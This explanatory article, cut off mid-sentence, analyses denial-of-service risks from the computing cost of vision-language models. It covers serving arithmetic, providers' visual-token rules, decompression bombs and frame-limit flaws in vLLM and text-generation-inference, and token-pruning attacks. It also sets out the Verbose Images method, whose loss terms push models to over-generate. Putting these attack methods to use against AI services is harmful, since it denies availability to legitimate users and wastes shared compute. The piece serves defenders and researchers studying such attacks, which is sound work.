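# Denial-of-service risks from the computing cost of large vision-language models

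## How a vision-language model answers a request and what each step costs

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and writes text in reply. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and steer robots. The models run on accelerators, which are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that many customers usually share. Of two requests that look alike from outside, one can need ten or a hundred times as much computation as the other, depending on the size of the image and the length of the answer. An attacker who learns what increases the computation can deliberately send requests that need a lot of it.

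A denial-of-service attack makes a service slow or unavailable for its legitimate users. In the familiar version, the attacker sends more traffic than the network links, connection tables or servers can handle, and the operator responds with rate limits, filters and spare capacity. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) contrast this flood with attacks that put the load inside each request. A single well-formed input of ordinary size can set off a disproportionate amount of computation, and filters that count requests or measure their size let it through. A limit of sixty requests a minute stops a flood, but sixty answers of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) take about a hundred times as much work to write as sixty answers of 100 tokens. Security researchers have long known of similar attacks, such as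 inputs that make every entry in a hash table collide.

An energy-latency attack is an input, or a piece of tampering, that raises a model's energy use or running time. The answer may still be correct, so a monitor that checks only answer quality can miss the attack. Researchers usually measure an attack's strength by its amplification factor, which is the resource use under attack divided by that of comparable ordinary requests. If an ordinary caption takes 60 tokens and a manipulated image produces one of 480, the factor for output length is 8. Some papers measure tokens, while others measure seconds, joules or arithmetic operations, and each chooses its own ordinary requests, so factors from different papers are rarely directly comparable. A large factor also doesn't necessarily mean an outage. Gu and colleagues say the outcome depends on how much of the response time the inflated stage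 takes up, how much slack the system has, whether a cap or timeout cuts the effect short, whether queues let it accumulate, and what the system does when an answer is late.

An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate how each change to an image alters the output. Anyone has this access if the developer publishes the weights. With black-box access, the attacker can use the model only through its interface. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attackers in the same way (CADE, *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy.

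### From photograph to answer

When a user uploads a photograph of a street and asks what is happening in it, an ordinary processor (CPU) first decodes the file, resizes the picture and cuts it into tiles or patches. This preparation can delay every later step. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 generative models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 data-centre GPUs. With an 8-billion-parameter VLM, the CPUs prepared images, and especially video, so slowly that the GPU worked on small batches and left some of its memory unused.

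The vision encoder, a neural network, turns each prepared patch into a vector. A small connecting network, the projector, then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which the language model can process in the same way as text tokens. The number of visual tokens depends on the model's design. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fixed-token models, such as InternVL3 and Gemma 3, from dynamic-resolution models, such as Qwen2-VL. A fixed-token model resizes every picture to one internal size, and the InternVL3 and Gemma 3 models tested in the paper used 265 tokens whether the original was small or large. Qwen2-VL works near the picture's native resolution, so it used 73 tokens for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and 1,033 for one of 896 × 896. Commercial providers use their own counting rules.

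The next step is prefill, in which the language model processes all the visual and text tokens in one parallel pass. Each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses again when it processes later tokens. The server stores these vectors in accelerator memory, in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire input again for every new token of the answer. Prefill ends with the first output token. The time to first token is measured from sending the request to receiving that token, so it also includes any queueing, image preparation and encoding.

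The model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a stage called decoding. At each step it takes the newest token, attends to everything in the KV cache, selects the next token and adds one key and value per layer to the cache. The average interval between these tokens is called the time per output token. Decoding continues until the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer, or the answer reaches an output cap, a fixed limit set for the request. Below that cap, the number of steps the server has to run depends on when the model produces the end-of-sequence token.

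A server decodes many requests at once. Under the older method, static batching, it started a group of requests together and waited for the longest to finish before starting the next group. Modern serving software uses continuous batching, in which a waiting request takes the place of another as soon as that one finishes. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as scheduling at the level of single decoding steps. Short requests no longer have to wait for a long one to finish, but all the requests being decoded still share the same memory.

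### The arithmetic of cost

Prefill and decoding strain different parts of the hardware. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives these demands from first principles, and most of the result follows from a few lines of arithmetic.

During prefill each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. The number of operations is therefore roughly

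2 × parameters × input tokens,

plus a term for attention. This holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a part, and for them the active parameters count. In Chung and colleagues' tests a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than a dense model with 32 billion.

Attention relates every input token to every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the input length. This computation is about 4 × layers × query heads × head dimension × input tokens², where the heads are parallel units of the attention mechanism and the head dimension is the length of the vectors inside each. Software that skips the pairs in which a token would attend to a later one saves up to half of this. The attention term adds little for short inputs but exceeds the first term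 for very long ones.

Decoding is slow for another reason. To produce one token, the accelerator has to fetch all the weights from its memory, and it does very little arithmetic with them before it needs them again for the next token. The fetching takes longer than the calculating, and engineers call such a step memory-bound. On Google's TPU v5e accelerator, by the textbook's calculation, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only once about 240 tokens share each reading of the weights. A prompt with an image in it easily supplies that many. A single request in decoding supplies one. For small batches the minimum time of a decoding step is

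(requests in the batch × KV cache per request + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth.

The remaining quantity is the KV cache itself. Each token adds

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Many recent models let several query heads share one KV head, which shrinks the cache without changing the number of query heads.

Qwen3 8B, an open language model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit numbers, which occupy 2 bytes each, its cache takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model architectures, derives the same figure from the model's configuration file. In a vision-language model with these dimensions, an image of 2,000 visual tokens needs about 295 MB of cache, in addition to the cache for the question,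 and the server holds that memory until the answer ends.

The table applies the formulas to this model on eight TPU v5e chips, which together can read about 6.5 trillion bytes and perform 1,600 trillion operations per second. It assumes 32 query heads and one request at a time. The times are lower bounds because the table also assumes perfect use of the hardware and leaves out the vision encoder and the few tokens of the question.

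| | Ordinary request | Image twice as wide and high | Answer ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Output tokens | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Prefill operations | 34 trillion | 166 trillion | 34 trillion |
| Prefill time | 0.02 s | 0.10 s | 0.02 s |
| Decoding time | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 5.1 s |
| KV cache at the end | 0.32 GB | 1.21 GB | 0.59 GB |

Doubling both sides of the picture quadruples the visual tokens in a dynamic-resolution model. Prefill work rises nearly fivefold because the attention term grows from 2.4 to 38 trillion operations, but the whole request takes only about a fifth longer, which the user would hardly notice. The longer answer takes roughly ten times as long as the ordinary request. On a shared server, the product of memory and time also matters, because other requests can't use the memory that one request holds. Compared with the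 ordinary request, this product is about five times as large for the larger image and about fourteen times as large for the longer answer.

Batching reduces the GPU time per request but doesn't change this pattern. If 32 of the ordinary requests decode together, each step reads the weights once and all 32 caches, and takes about 4 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 for a single request. Each request's share of the time falls about twentyfold, so providers want large batches, but the KV cache limits their size. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a GPU with 48 GB of memory and let the serving software use 90 per cent of it. The weights take 16 GB, so about 27 GB would remain for the cache. That would hold some 184,000 tokens, or about ninety images of 2,000 tokens each if no answers were stored.

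Other models need very different amounts of memory for their caches, so a number of tokens that fills one server's memory may take up little of another's. Raschka's figures imply about 49 MB for 2,000 tokens in Qwen3-Next 80B, a larger model in which only every fourth layer keeps a growing cache, and about 1.7 GB in Gemma 4 31B if the server retains every token in every layer. In DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which compresses its cache and shares it between layers, the growing part comes to about 6 MB. These are logical sizes. Padding and temporary buffers raise actual memory use, and storing the cache at lower precision reduces it.

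### What happens with real images and answers

Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of both changes on a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, running one request at a time. The rows below show results for two of the models they tested, given either a request to describe the image or a question that called for a one-word answer.

| Model and request | Visual tokens | Output tokens | Prefill | Decoding | Energy |
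|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 224 × 224, description | 73 | 146 | 1.6 s | 23.5 s | 358 J |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 448 × 448, description | 265 | 102 | 6.3 s | 16.6 s | 324 J |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 896 × 896, description | 1,033 | 109 | 18.7 s | 15.8 s | 492 J |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 448 × 448, one word | 265 | 3 | 5.7 s | 0.2 s | about 87 J |
| InternVL3-1B, 448 × 448, description | 265 | 398 | 1.8 s | 18.0 s | 291 J |
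| InternVL3-1B, 448 × 448, one word | 265 | 3 | 1.8 s | 0.07 s | 28 J |

With fourteen times the visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL took about twelve times as long on prefill, but total energy use rose by only 37 per cent, partly because the model happened to write a longer description of the smallest image. Limiting the answer to one word reduced energy use by 73 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL and 90 per cent in InternVL3. An image's content can affect energy use more than its size does. InternVL3-1B used between 104 and 428 joules on unmanipulated images of the same resolution, because it wrote more about crowded scenes.

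### How the energy divides between stages

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, found that energy use and response time rose roughly linearly with output length. Their models, including BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, are now several generations old, but Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception*, found the same relationship for energy in eight newer VLMs running on a Jetson AGX Thor. For each model, a straight line accounted for at least 96.9 per cent of the variation in energy.

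The line's slope and starting point determine which stage dominates. Zhan and colleagues put decoding at 86 to 97 per cent of total energy and estimated that an output token takes 11 to 39 times as long as an input token. The energy range comes from images of 448 × 448 pixels on a laptop GPU. When they ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the Jetson, decoding's share fell from 94 per cent with the smallest image to 46 per cent with the largest. So the claim that "seeing is free" holds for modest images and long answers, but not when a dynamic-resolution model receives a large image and gives a short answer.

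Duan and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models and found a lower share for decoding, 53 to 82 per cent for full descriptions. They attribute the gap mainly to a wider choice of vision encoders, some of them very inefficient, and to compressed weights that reduce the energy used in decoding. The energy used per output token rose steadily with model size, from 0.28 joules in a 1-billion-parameter model to about 2.2 in models of 8 billion and 3.2 in one of 12 billion. Taking in one image used between 15 and 119 joules, but this did not rise steadily with model size. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters used 88 joules per image, while InternVL3 with 8 billion used 65. Depending on the model, taking in an image used as much energy as generating 15 to 67 output tokens. Generating a paragraph of text therefore uses more energy than taking in the image, but generating a one-line caption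 may not.

Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, reached a compatible result with cheaper equipment. They forced a 2-billion-parameter model to write answers of set lengths between 1 and 256 tokens, on a Raspberry Pi with an add-on accelerator and on a small Jetson board. This let them separate the fixed energy of a request from the energy that grows with the length of the answer. At typical lengths, generating the answer used far more energy than processing the image. The Jetson used less fixed energy but more energy per token, so the Raspberry Pi used less energy overall once answers exceeded about 40 tokens. A provider therefore cannot assume that a request that uses a lot of energy on one machine will use as much on another.

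When a request combines many images with a short answer, processing the images takes most of the energy, rather than generating the answer. For a robot that takes in ten camera frames and then issues a ten-token command, Duan and colleagues calculate that processing the frames takes 92 to 97 per cent of the energy. They multiplied their single-image measurements rather than running a full camera system, and reusing parts of near-identical frames would lower the figure. Still, it is hard to doubt that the frames take the larger share, because processing each one takes as much energy as generating dozens of words.

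Images add to energy use in two stages, vision encoding and prefill, and models differ in which stage uses more. In *Modality Inflation*, Moghadampanah, Rezaei Shahmirzadi and colleagues (2025) gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same picture on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, and fixed the answer at 32 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL used 20.8 joules in its vision encoder, six times as much as the older LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder used only 9.5 joules, but it turned the picture into 3,715 visual tokens, and prefill then took 95.8 joules, against 8.1 in InternVL3. An attacker would therefore target the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL and the number of visual tokens in LLaVA-OneVision. The short, fixed answers deliberately kept decoding small, so the results are a poor guide to how energy use is divided among the stages in ordinary use.

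Moghadampanah and colleagues also compared each model with a text-only counterpart that received the same number of input tokens and generated only one token. The image raised energy use by 17 to 94 per cent. In the model with the 94 per cent rise, response time increased by 179 per cent because the GPU ran well below full power while it encoded the image. On small devices, Zhan and colleagues found that power stayed steady to within 5 per cent, so energy use was roughly proportional to time. On data-centre hardware, a stage that uses a modest share of the energy may take a larger share of the time, and time matters more for availability.

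Most of these experiments ran one request at a time. In *A Matter of Stages*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured a server under a steady stream of real users' image conversations, with one Nvidia L40S GPU each for encoding, prefill and decoding. For Nemotron Nano VL, an 8-billion-parameter model, encoding took 23 per cent of the energy, prefill 31 per cent and decoding 46 per cent. These shares include the power each GPU drew while waiting for work. In a similar run with Qwen3-VL, the encoding GPU was busy less than 7 per cent of the time but still drew 107 watts, while the decoding GPU was busy throughout and drew 262 watts. The energy shares therefore understate how much of the actual work decoding does.

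In large data centres, Chung and colleagues found that image input raised the energy per output token to between 1.1 and 5.2 times that of text alone, and video to between 1.3 and 15 times. They did not break this down by stage. For text models, they found that problem-solving with step-by-step reasoning produced about ten times as many tokens as ordinary conversation (6,988 against 717 on average) and used 25 times the energy per answer. Each token took about two and a half times as much energy because long answers fill the KV cache, so fewer requests fit into a batch. With one 32-billion-parameter model on a single B200, the largest batch fell from 512 requests to 128.

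### Why cost becomes an availability risk

High cost is more than a financial problem because providers cannot add capacity whenever they like. Chung and colleagues point out that new sources of electricity take years to plan, approve and build, while demand for AI computing rises much faster. Providers respond by putting as many tenants (the customers or accounts that share a system) as they can on each accelerator, and a system running close to its limit handles extra work badly.

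Sun and colleagues saw this happen without an attacker when they slowed the prefill GPU to 40 per cent of its top clock speed to save energy. At 10 requests a second, the average time to first token rose by 77 per cent, to 0.73 seconds. At 15 requests a second, it rose from 0.57 to 27.4 seconds, and the peak prefill queue grew from 17 to 775 requests. Heavier requests affect a queue in much the same way as slower hardware, so an attacker who makes each prefill take more computation could overload a busy service but would achieve little against a quiet one.

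Memory can also run out without an attack. When the team served LLaVA-1.5, which has a large KV cache per token, at 12 requests a second, the cache on the decoding GPU filled up. The server interrupted requests 18 times to free space, and the time per output token was 73 per cent higher than when three GPUs each handled all stages.

A provider could avoid such limits if it knew in advance how much computing each request would need. It can come close to knowing this for the image, because the image's dimensions and the model's design determine the number of visual tokens before encoding begins, but it can't know it for the answer. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, energy use varied fourfold for the same image size and question. They advise anyone planning for the worst case to budget for the output cap rather than the average length.

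Following that advice limits how many requests a shared server can handle at once. In the earlier example, the GPU has room for 184,000 tokens of cache, and each request has 2,000 visual tokens and an output cap of 8,000. A server that reserves space for the longest possible answer can admit 18 requests at once. If it allows for answers of only 200 tokens, it can admit about 83, and most of the time that is enough space. If enough answers run longer, the memory fills while requests are still in progress, and the server has to interrupt some of them or turn new ones away.

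## Images and videos that are expensive to take in

The large providers publish rules for calculating the number of visual tokens from an image's size. These rules limit how much prefill work and cache memory a user can demand with one picture, but not the work of fetching and unpacking the file, which comes first and has been the source of several security flaws in open serving software.

### How providers count visual tokens

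OpenAI covers the picture with patches of 32 × 32 pixels and counts a partly filled patch as a whole one. For its recent models the number of billed tokens is

1.2 × ⌈width ÷ 32⌉ × ⌈height ÷ 32⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The rule for Claude models in Anthropic's *Vision* uses patches of 28 × 28 pixels and no multiplier. Both companies shrink pictures that exceed certain limits before they count. Google instead gives each picture a token budget. According to Google's *Media resolution*, the budget for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models is about 1,120 tokens by default, and users can choose settings from 280 to 2,240.

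The table applies the rules to a thumbnail and to a picture that fills a 4K screen.

| Model and setting | 200 × 200 pixels | 3,840 × 2,160 pixels | Maximum for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 59 | 9,792 | 36,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | 59 | about 2,930 | 3,000 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 64 | 4,784 | 4,784 |
| Earlier Claude models | 64 | 1,560 | 1,568 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | up to 1,120 | up to 1,120 | about 1,120 |

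With GPT-6 Astra's default setting, the 4K picture takes 166 times as many tokens as the thumbnail. With Gemini, size makes little or no difference to the maximum number of tokens, so an attacker gains little or nothing by enlarging the picture. Users can cut the 4K picture to 173 tokens by choosing OpenAI's "low" detail setting, which shrinks it to fit within 512 × 512 pixels. But the names of the settings are not a reliable guide, because GPT-5.4 allows up to 6,144 patches at "low" and only 2,500 at "high".

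OpenAI's default limit per image rose from 2,500 patches with GPT-5.4 to 10,000 with GPT-5.5 and 30,000 with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. With the last two models, the service rejects larger images instead of shrinking them. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 × 6,000 pixel image needs 35,344 patches and fails at the "original" setting, but fits into 2,500 patches at "high". Anthropic's limit roughly tripled with Claude 4.7. Providers can't simply go back to the old limits, because users need the extra detail to read dense documents and operate computers from screenshots.

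Older models often count tiles, which are much larger squares. GPT-4o first shrinks the 4K picture to 1,365 × 768 pixels and covers it with six tiles of 512 × 512. The charge is 85 tokens plus 170 per tile, or 1,105 in all. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, uses the same tiles, but the charge for the same picture is 36,835 tokens. The smaller model is unlikely to process 33 times as many vectors, so billed tokens probably reflect pricing as well as computation. Researchers therefore can't tell from the bill alone how much computation a closed model uses.

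Google's *Image understanding* also still gives a tile rule, with 258 tokens per tile. A 960 × 540 pixel picture and the 4K picture both come to six tiles, or 1,548 tokens, because tile size grows with the picture. *Incorrect Image Token Calculation Results in Overcharging*, a post on Google's developer forum, links this rule to Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. The poster expected 258 tokens for a 384 × 128 pixel picture but was charged for 1,032. A business budgeting for images should therefore check the published rule against the token counts on its own requests.

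An image's pixel count can also be a poor guide to its number of patches. Under a patch rule, a strip 3,200 pixels long and one pixel high covers 100 patches, while a square image with about as many pixels covers four.

### Many images and long videos

OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images in one request, and Google accepts up to 3,600. Anthropic accepts 100 for models with a context window (the most tokens a model can handle at once) of 200,000 tokens, and 600 for its other models. These limits cannot all be reached at full resolution. At Gemini's default setting, 3,600 images would need about four million tokens, four times the capacity of a one-million-token context window. At the lowest setting, they would need about one million. The context window is therefore often the tightest limit on the model's work, but a server may have to fetch and unpack many files before it detects that a request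 is too long.

Images also accumulate over a conversation when the client resends the whole history with every turn. Anthropic counts the resent images, along with screenshots from computer-use tools, towards a threshold of 20, above which a stricter limit on dimensions applies to every image in the request. An agent that takes screenshots of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels adds 2,691 tokens with each one, so if it keeps them all, its fiftieth request contains about 135,000 visual tokens. A server can avoid repeating the prefill by keeping the earlier results, but it needs memory to hold them.

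For video, the number of tokens is roughly

seconds × (frames per second × tokens per frame + audio tokens per second).

Google samples one frame of video per second unless the user sets another rate. At 70 tokens per frame and 25 tokens per second of sound, an hour of video takes 342,000 tokens. The high setting uses 280 tokens per frame, which raises the total to about 1.1 million. These figures agree with Google's guidance that a context window of one million tokens holds about three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high. Doubling the frame rate would double the tokens used for frames.

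Some Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model selects which parts of a video to load. Google says this uses up to 88 per cent fewer tokens for long videos. The mode lowers average token use, but the provider can no longer calculate the number of tokens beforehand, because it depends on the question, the content and which parts the model selects.

### The work before the model runs

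A server can usually read a picture's dimensions from the first part of the file, but it generally has to decompress the rest to resize the picture. Anthropic accepts pictures of up to 8,000 × 8,000 pixels in files of up to 10 MB. At three bytes per pixel, the largest of these takes up 192 MB once decompressed. After resizing, it uses no more tokens than the 4K picture in the table, although the server has decompressed nearly eight times as many pixels. Some decoders can shrink a JPEG while they decompress it, which avoids part of this work. OpenAI counts image tokens towards its tokens-per-minute limits, but a limit of that kind is based on the resized picture and doesn't account for the work of decompressing and resizing it.

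File size is a poor guide to decoded size because compression depends on content. A large area of a single colour compresses to almost nothing, so a small file can decode to a very large image. Security engineers call a file made to do this a decompression bomb. A recent case involved audio in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving language models. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026), vLLM limited the size of the compressed upload but not of the decoded audio, so a 25 MB file could grow to about 14.9 GB, almost 600 times its size. GitLab gives 0.19.0 as the version tested and links to a code change and the pre-release 0.23.1rc0. The same mistake is possible with any compressed format, including image formats.

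Video needs still more preparation. Most video formats store many frames as differences from their neighbours, so a server that samples one frame per second may have to decode many others and discard them. Two videos of equal length can produce the same number of visual tokens but need very different amounts of decoding. Google lets paying customers upload files of up to 20 GB.

CPUs often do this work, and they can be too slow even for ordinary images and videos. When a request contains a web address instead of a file, the server also has to download the picture, so the wait depends on a computer the provider doesn't control.

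### Flaws in open serving software

Hugging Face, which hosts and serves open models, set no limit on image downloads in version 3.3.6 of its server, text-generation-inference. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-0599 Detail*, the software looked for image links in the user's text, downloaded each file whole into memory and copied it before decoding. An attacker without an account could use up memory, processor time and network bandwidth this way, even if the server later refused the request. Gu and colleagues distinguish caps on the work that enters a resource-intensive stage from caps on the results that leave it. A check after the download can protect the GPU, but the download has already used the other resources.

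The vLLM engine normally takes 32 frames from a video, but according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, it applied no frame limit to videos that arrived as a series of separate JPEG pictures. The flaw affected versions from 0.7.0 up to, but not including, 0.19.0. GitLab also lists eight security notices for this flaw from Red Hat, which sells enterprise software, so operators who run vLLM inside another company's product need to check that company's updates too.

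A related flaw affected Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, for which vLLM selected video frames by a different method. The user could raise the maximum number of frames in the request itself. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* reports that 74 extra bytes raised the server's peak memory from 2,271 to 13,629 MiB. The attacker did not have to log in or ask the model for an answer. A fix proposed for another frame-limit flaw did not cover this method. A single frame limit set by an operator may therefore not apply to every model.

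Other inputs crash the server without needing much computation at all:

- A specially made, very small image could stop vLLM when it served models using its Idefics3 vision code. According to OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026), which reprints the project's advisory, the image's dimensions were ambiguous and led to a mismatch in the data. GitLab gives the affected versions as 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.12.0, which contains the fix.
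- vLLM could also mistake ordinary text for the markers that show where an image or video belongs. It then looked for picture data that did not exist, and the worker process could stop. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists versions from 0.6.1 up to the fix in 0.20.0.

An amplification factor is a poor measure of such crashes, because one request that takes little computation can end the work of everyone on the server. The crashes are also easier to fix than the problem of valid input that takes a lot of computation, since the project can correct the faulty code without restricting legitimate users. However, a single upgrade may not fix every flaw. vLLM 0.19.0 includes the video fix but still has the flaw with the image markers. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for vllm in pypi* lists further problems with image processing for DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads documents,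 and with files in the EPS graphics format. The EPS flaw is more serious than a loss of availability because it could also let an attacker run code on the server.

### How image requests delay text requests

Text and image requests often pass through the same software before they reach a GPU. The Hugging Face flaw was in the router, which receives requests, and the Qwen flaw exhausted the memory of vLLM's API server, which does a similar job. If either process fails, users who sent only text also lose the service.

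Other users' requests can also wait behind an image request at the GPU. A request with twenty images of 2,500 visual tokens each has 50,000 visual tokens to prefill. By the earlier formulas, this takes at least 1.4 seconds for a model with the dimensions of Qwen3 8B on the eight-chip machine from the earlier example, while a text question of 500 tokens takes about 0.005 seconds. If the question arrives just after the images and the server doesn't divide the long prefill into smaller pieces, the user who asked it spends nearly all of the wait on the image prefill. The images would also fill 27 per cent of the cache on the 48 GB GPU described earlier.

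Some providers could reduce the delay by running the vision encoder on separate GPUs, as Sun and colleagues did in their experiment, so that text requests don't have to wait for it. The visual tokens still have to go through prefill and occupy the KV cache, so this helps most with models whose encoders are slow, and much less with models like LLaVA-OneVision that produce many visual tokens. The encoder also needs its own GPUs, which may sit idle most of the time.

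### Models that drop visual tokens

Many visual tokens add little to an answer. If half of a photograph is blue sky, a model can often describe the scene without most of the sky's tokens. Engineers therefore build models that score the tokens and drop the least useful ones, a technique called token pruning, so that later layers have fewer tokens to process and store.

If the number of dropped tokens depends on the image, an attacker can try to make every patch look important. Two research attacks, SlowFormer in 2023 and DeSparsify in 2024, did this to vision transformers, the type of network in most vision encoders. The tests used image classifiers, which label images instead of generating text, so the results can't be used to predict the response time of a current VLM, where decoding often takes longer than processing the image.

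An attack that defeats pruning can do only limited damage, because the model ends up doing about the same work as one without pruning. If a VLM normally keeps 500 of 2,000 visual tokens, an attack that makes it keep all of them quadruples the number left after the pruning step. Gu and colleagues note that the attacked model can even need more computation than an unpruned one, and scoring the tokens is one source of the extra work. The greater danger is that a provider plans its memory on the assumption that pruning will work. In the earlier Qwen3 8B example, the cache for each image would grow from 74 to 295 MB, so a provider that had planned for 74 MB would run out of memory with a quarter of the images it expected to serve.

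A model that always keeps a fixed number of tokens avoids this problem. An attacker may still make it drop the wrong tokens, which harms the answer but doesn't increase the computation needed to read the image. Google's agentic video mode uses a variable number of tokens. If it normally saved 88 per cent of them, a video that forced the model to load everything would raise the number about eightfold. This figure is calculated from Google's best case and was not measured in an attack.

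## Images altered to make the model write too much

An attacker can make a model write long past the point where it would normally stop by altering a picture so slightly that most people see no difference. Most published attacks of this kind assume white-box access, but a few, such as VLMInferSlow, don't need it.

### From sponge examples to captioning models

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to increase a neural network's energy use. Image classifiers return only a label, so the attack makes the calculation itself use more energy instead of lengthening the output. Many intermediate results in a neural network are zero, and some accelerators save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge image is designed to produce as few zeros as possible. The attack depends on the hardware. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary GPU software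 generally doesn't skip scattered zeros automatically, so there is often no energy saving for the attack to remove.

In 2022, Chen and colleagues introduced NICGSlowDown, an attack that makes small captioning models write longer captions. These models used one network to process the picture and another to write the caption word by word, so each extra word required another run of the second network. NICGSlowDown altered the picture to lower the scores of the end-of-sequence token and of the words that the model would otherwise have chosen. This works when a model always gives the same caption for the same picture, but VLMs often choose among likely tokens at random, so the attacker has no fixed caption to target.

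### The three objectives of Verbose Images

Gao and colleagues designed their 2024 attack, Verbose Images, for VLMs. The attacker runs the model on a picture and scores the answer with a formula called the loss. The attacker then calculates how each pixel affects the score and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is repeated many times, with a limit on the total shift to keep the change hard to see.

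The loss has three parts. The first is the average probability of the end-of-sequence token over the N positions of the answer:

L₁ = (1 ÷ N) × Σ pᵢ(end).

The attacker can't know in advance where the answer will end, so this part lowers the probability of ending at every position. This has a limited effect by itself. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that writes its usual short caption will still reach a natural end. The other two parts therefore push the model away from its usual wording.

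The second part raises the model's uncertainty over each token:

L₂ = Σ D(pᵢ, U).

Here pᵢ is the model's probability distribution over tokens at position i, and U is the distribution in which every token is equally likely. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far pᵢ is from U. With a vocabulary of V tokens, D(pᵢ, U) equals log V minus the entropy of pᵢ, so the loss is lowest when the model gives every token the same probability.

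The third part diversifies the hidden states, which are the model's internal vectors for the tokens it has written:

L₃ = −‖[h₁; h₂; …; h_N]‖∗.

The brackets stack the vectors into a matrix. Gao and colleagues wanted to raise its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, but rank is very hard to optimise. They used the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, as a substitute. Because of the minus sign, a lower loss means a larger norm and more varied content.

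The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the three parts. The team attacked BLIP-2 with every combination of the parts to see what each contributes. Without an attack, BLIP-2's captions of photographs from MS-COCO, a standard image collection, averaged 9 tokens.

| Parts of the loss | Average answer under attack |
|---|---|
| End-of-sequence only | 119 tokens |
| Uncertainty only | 140 tokens |
| Diversity only | 104 tokens |
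| End-of-sequence and uncertainty | 178 tokens |
| End-of-sequence and diversity | 151 tokens |
| Uncertainty and diversity | 177 tokens |
| All three | 227 tokens |

Removing the uncertainty part of the attack shortened the answers by 76 tokens. Removing either of the other two parts, one of which targets the end-of-sequence token, shortened them by about 50. Adjusting the parts' weights during the optimisation mattered just as much. Without this adjustment, the full attack produced answers of only 152 tokens.

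### What Verbose Images achieved

The main experiment tested four models on 1,000 images each from MS-COCO and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The output cap was 512 tokens, and the attacker had white-box access. The table gives the averages for MS-COCO.

| Model | Output tokens | Factor | Response time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 → 319 | 31.8 | 0.2 → 5.1 s | 9.5 → 407 J |
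| BLIP-2 | 9 → 227 | 25.7 | 0.4 → 8.0 s | 16 → 322 J |
| InstructBLIP | 64 → 140 | 2.2 | 3.0 → 6.2 s | 152 → 316 J |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 → 321 | 7.1 | 10.4 → 67.1 s | 330 → 2,113 J |

Gao and colleagues summarise these results as a 7.87-fold increase. They averaged the lengths over all four models before dividing, so the models with long ordinary answers count for more. The average of the four separate factors is 16.7. The factors range from about 2 to 32, so neither number describes any one model well.

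Random noise of the same strength hardly changed the answers, so the alterations have to be calculated. The older methods, the sponge method and NICGSlowDown, worked less well. They produced 23 and 104 tokens respectively on BLIP-2, and about 93 each on InstructBLIP.

Answer lengths also varied widely between pictures. For BLIP-2, the standard deviation was 171 tokens around a mean of 227, because answers tended to be either very long or short. Some pictures failed to lengthen the answer. Others were so hard for InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 to interpret that the model apologised and declined to describe them, which takes very little computation.

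Much of the extra text was wrong. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture rose from 12 to 52 per cent for BLIP-2 and from 11 to 80 per cent for BLIP.

Making such a picture also takes a lot of computing. The full optimisation against BLIP-2 took 442 seconds and used 67,231 joules on an Nvidia A100, while each use of the picture made the service use about 305 joules more than an ordinary one would. The attacker would have to use the same picture about 220 times before the service had used as much extra energy as the attacker. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker would send many copies of each picture.

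### The output cap limits the factor

No answer can be longer than the output cap, so the average answer under attack can't be either. It follows that
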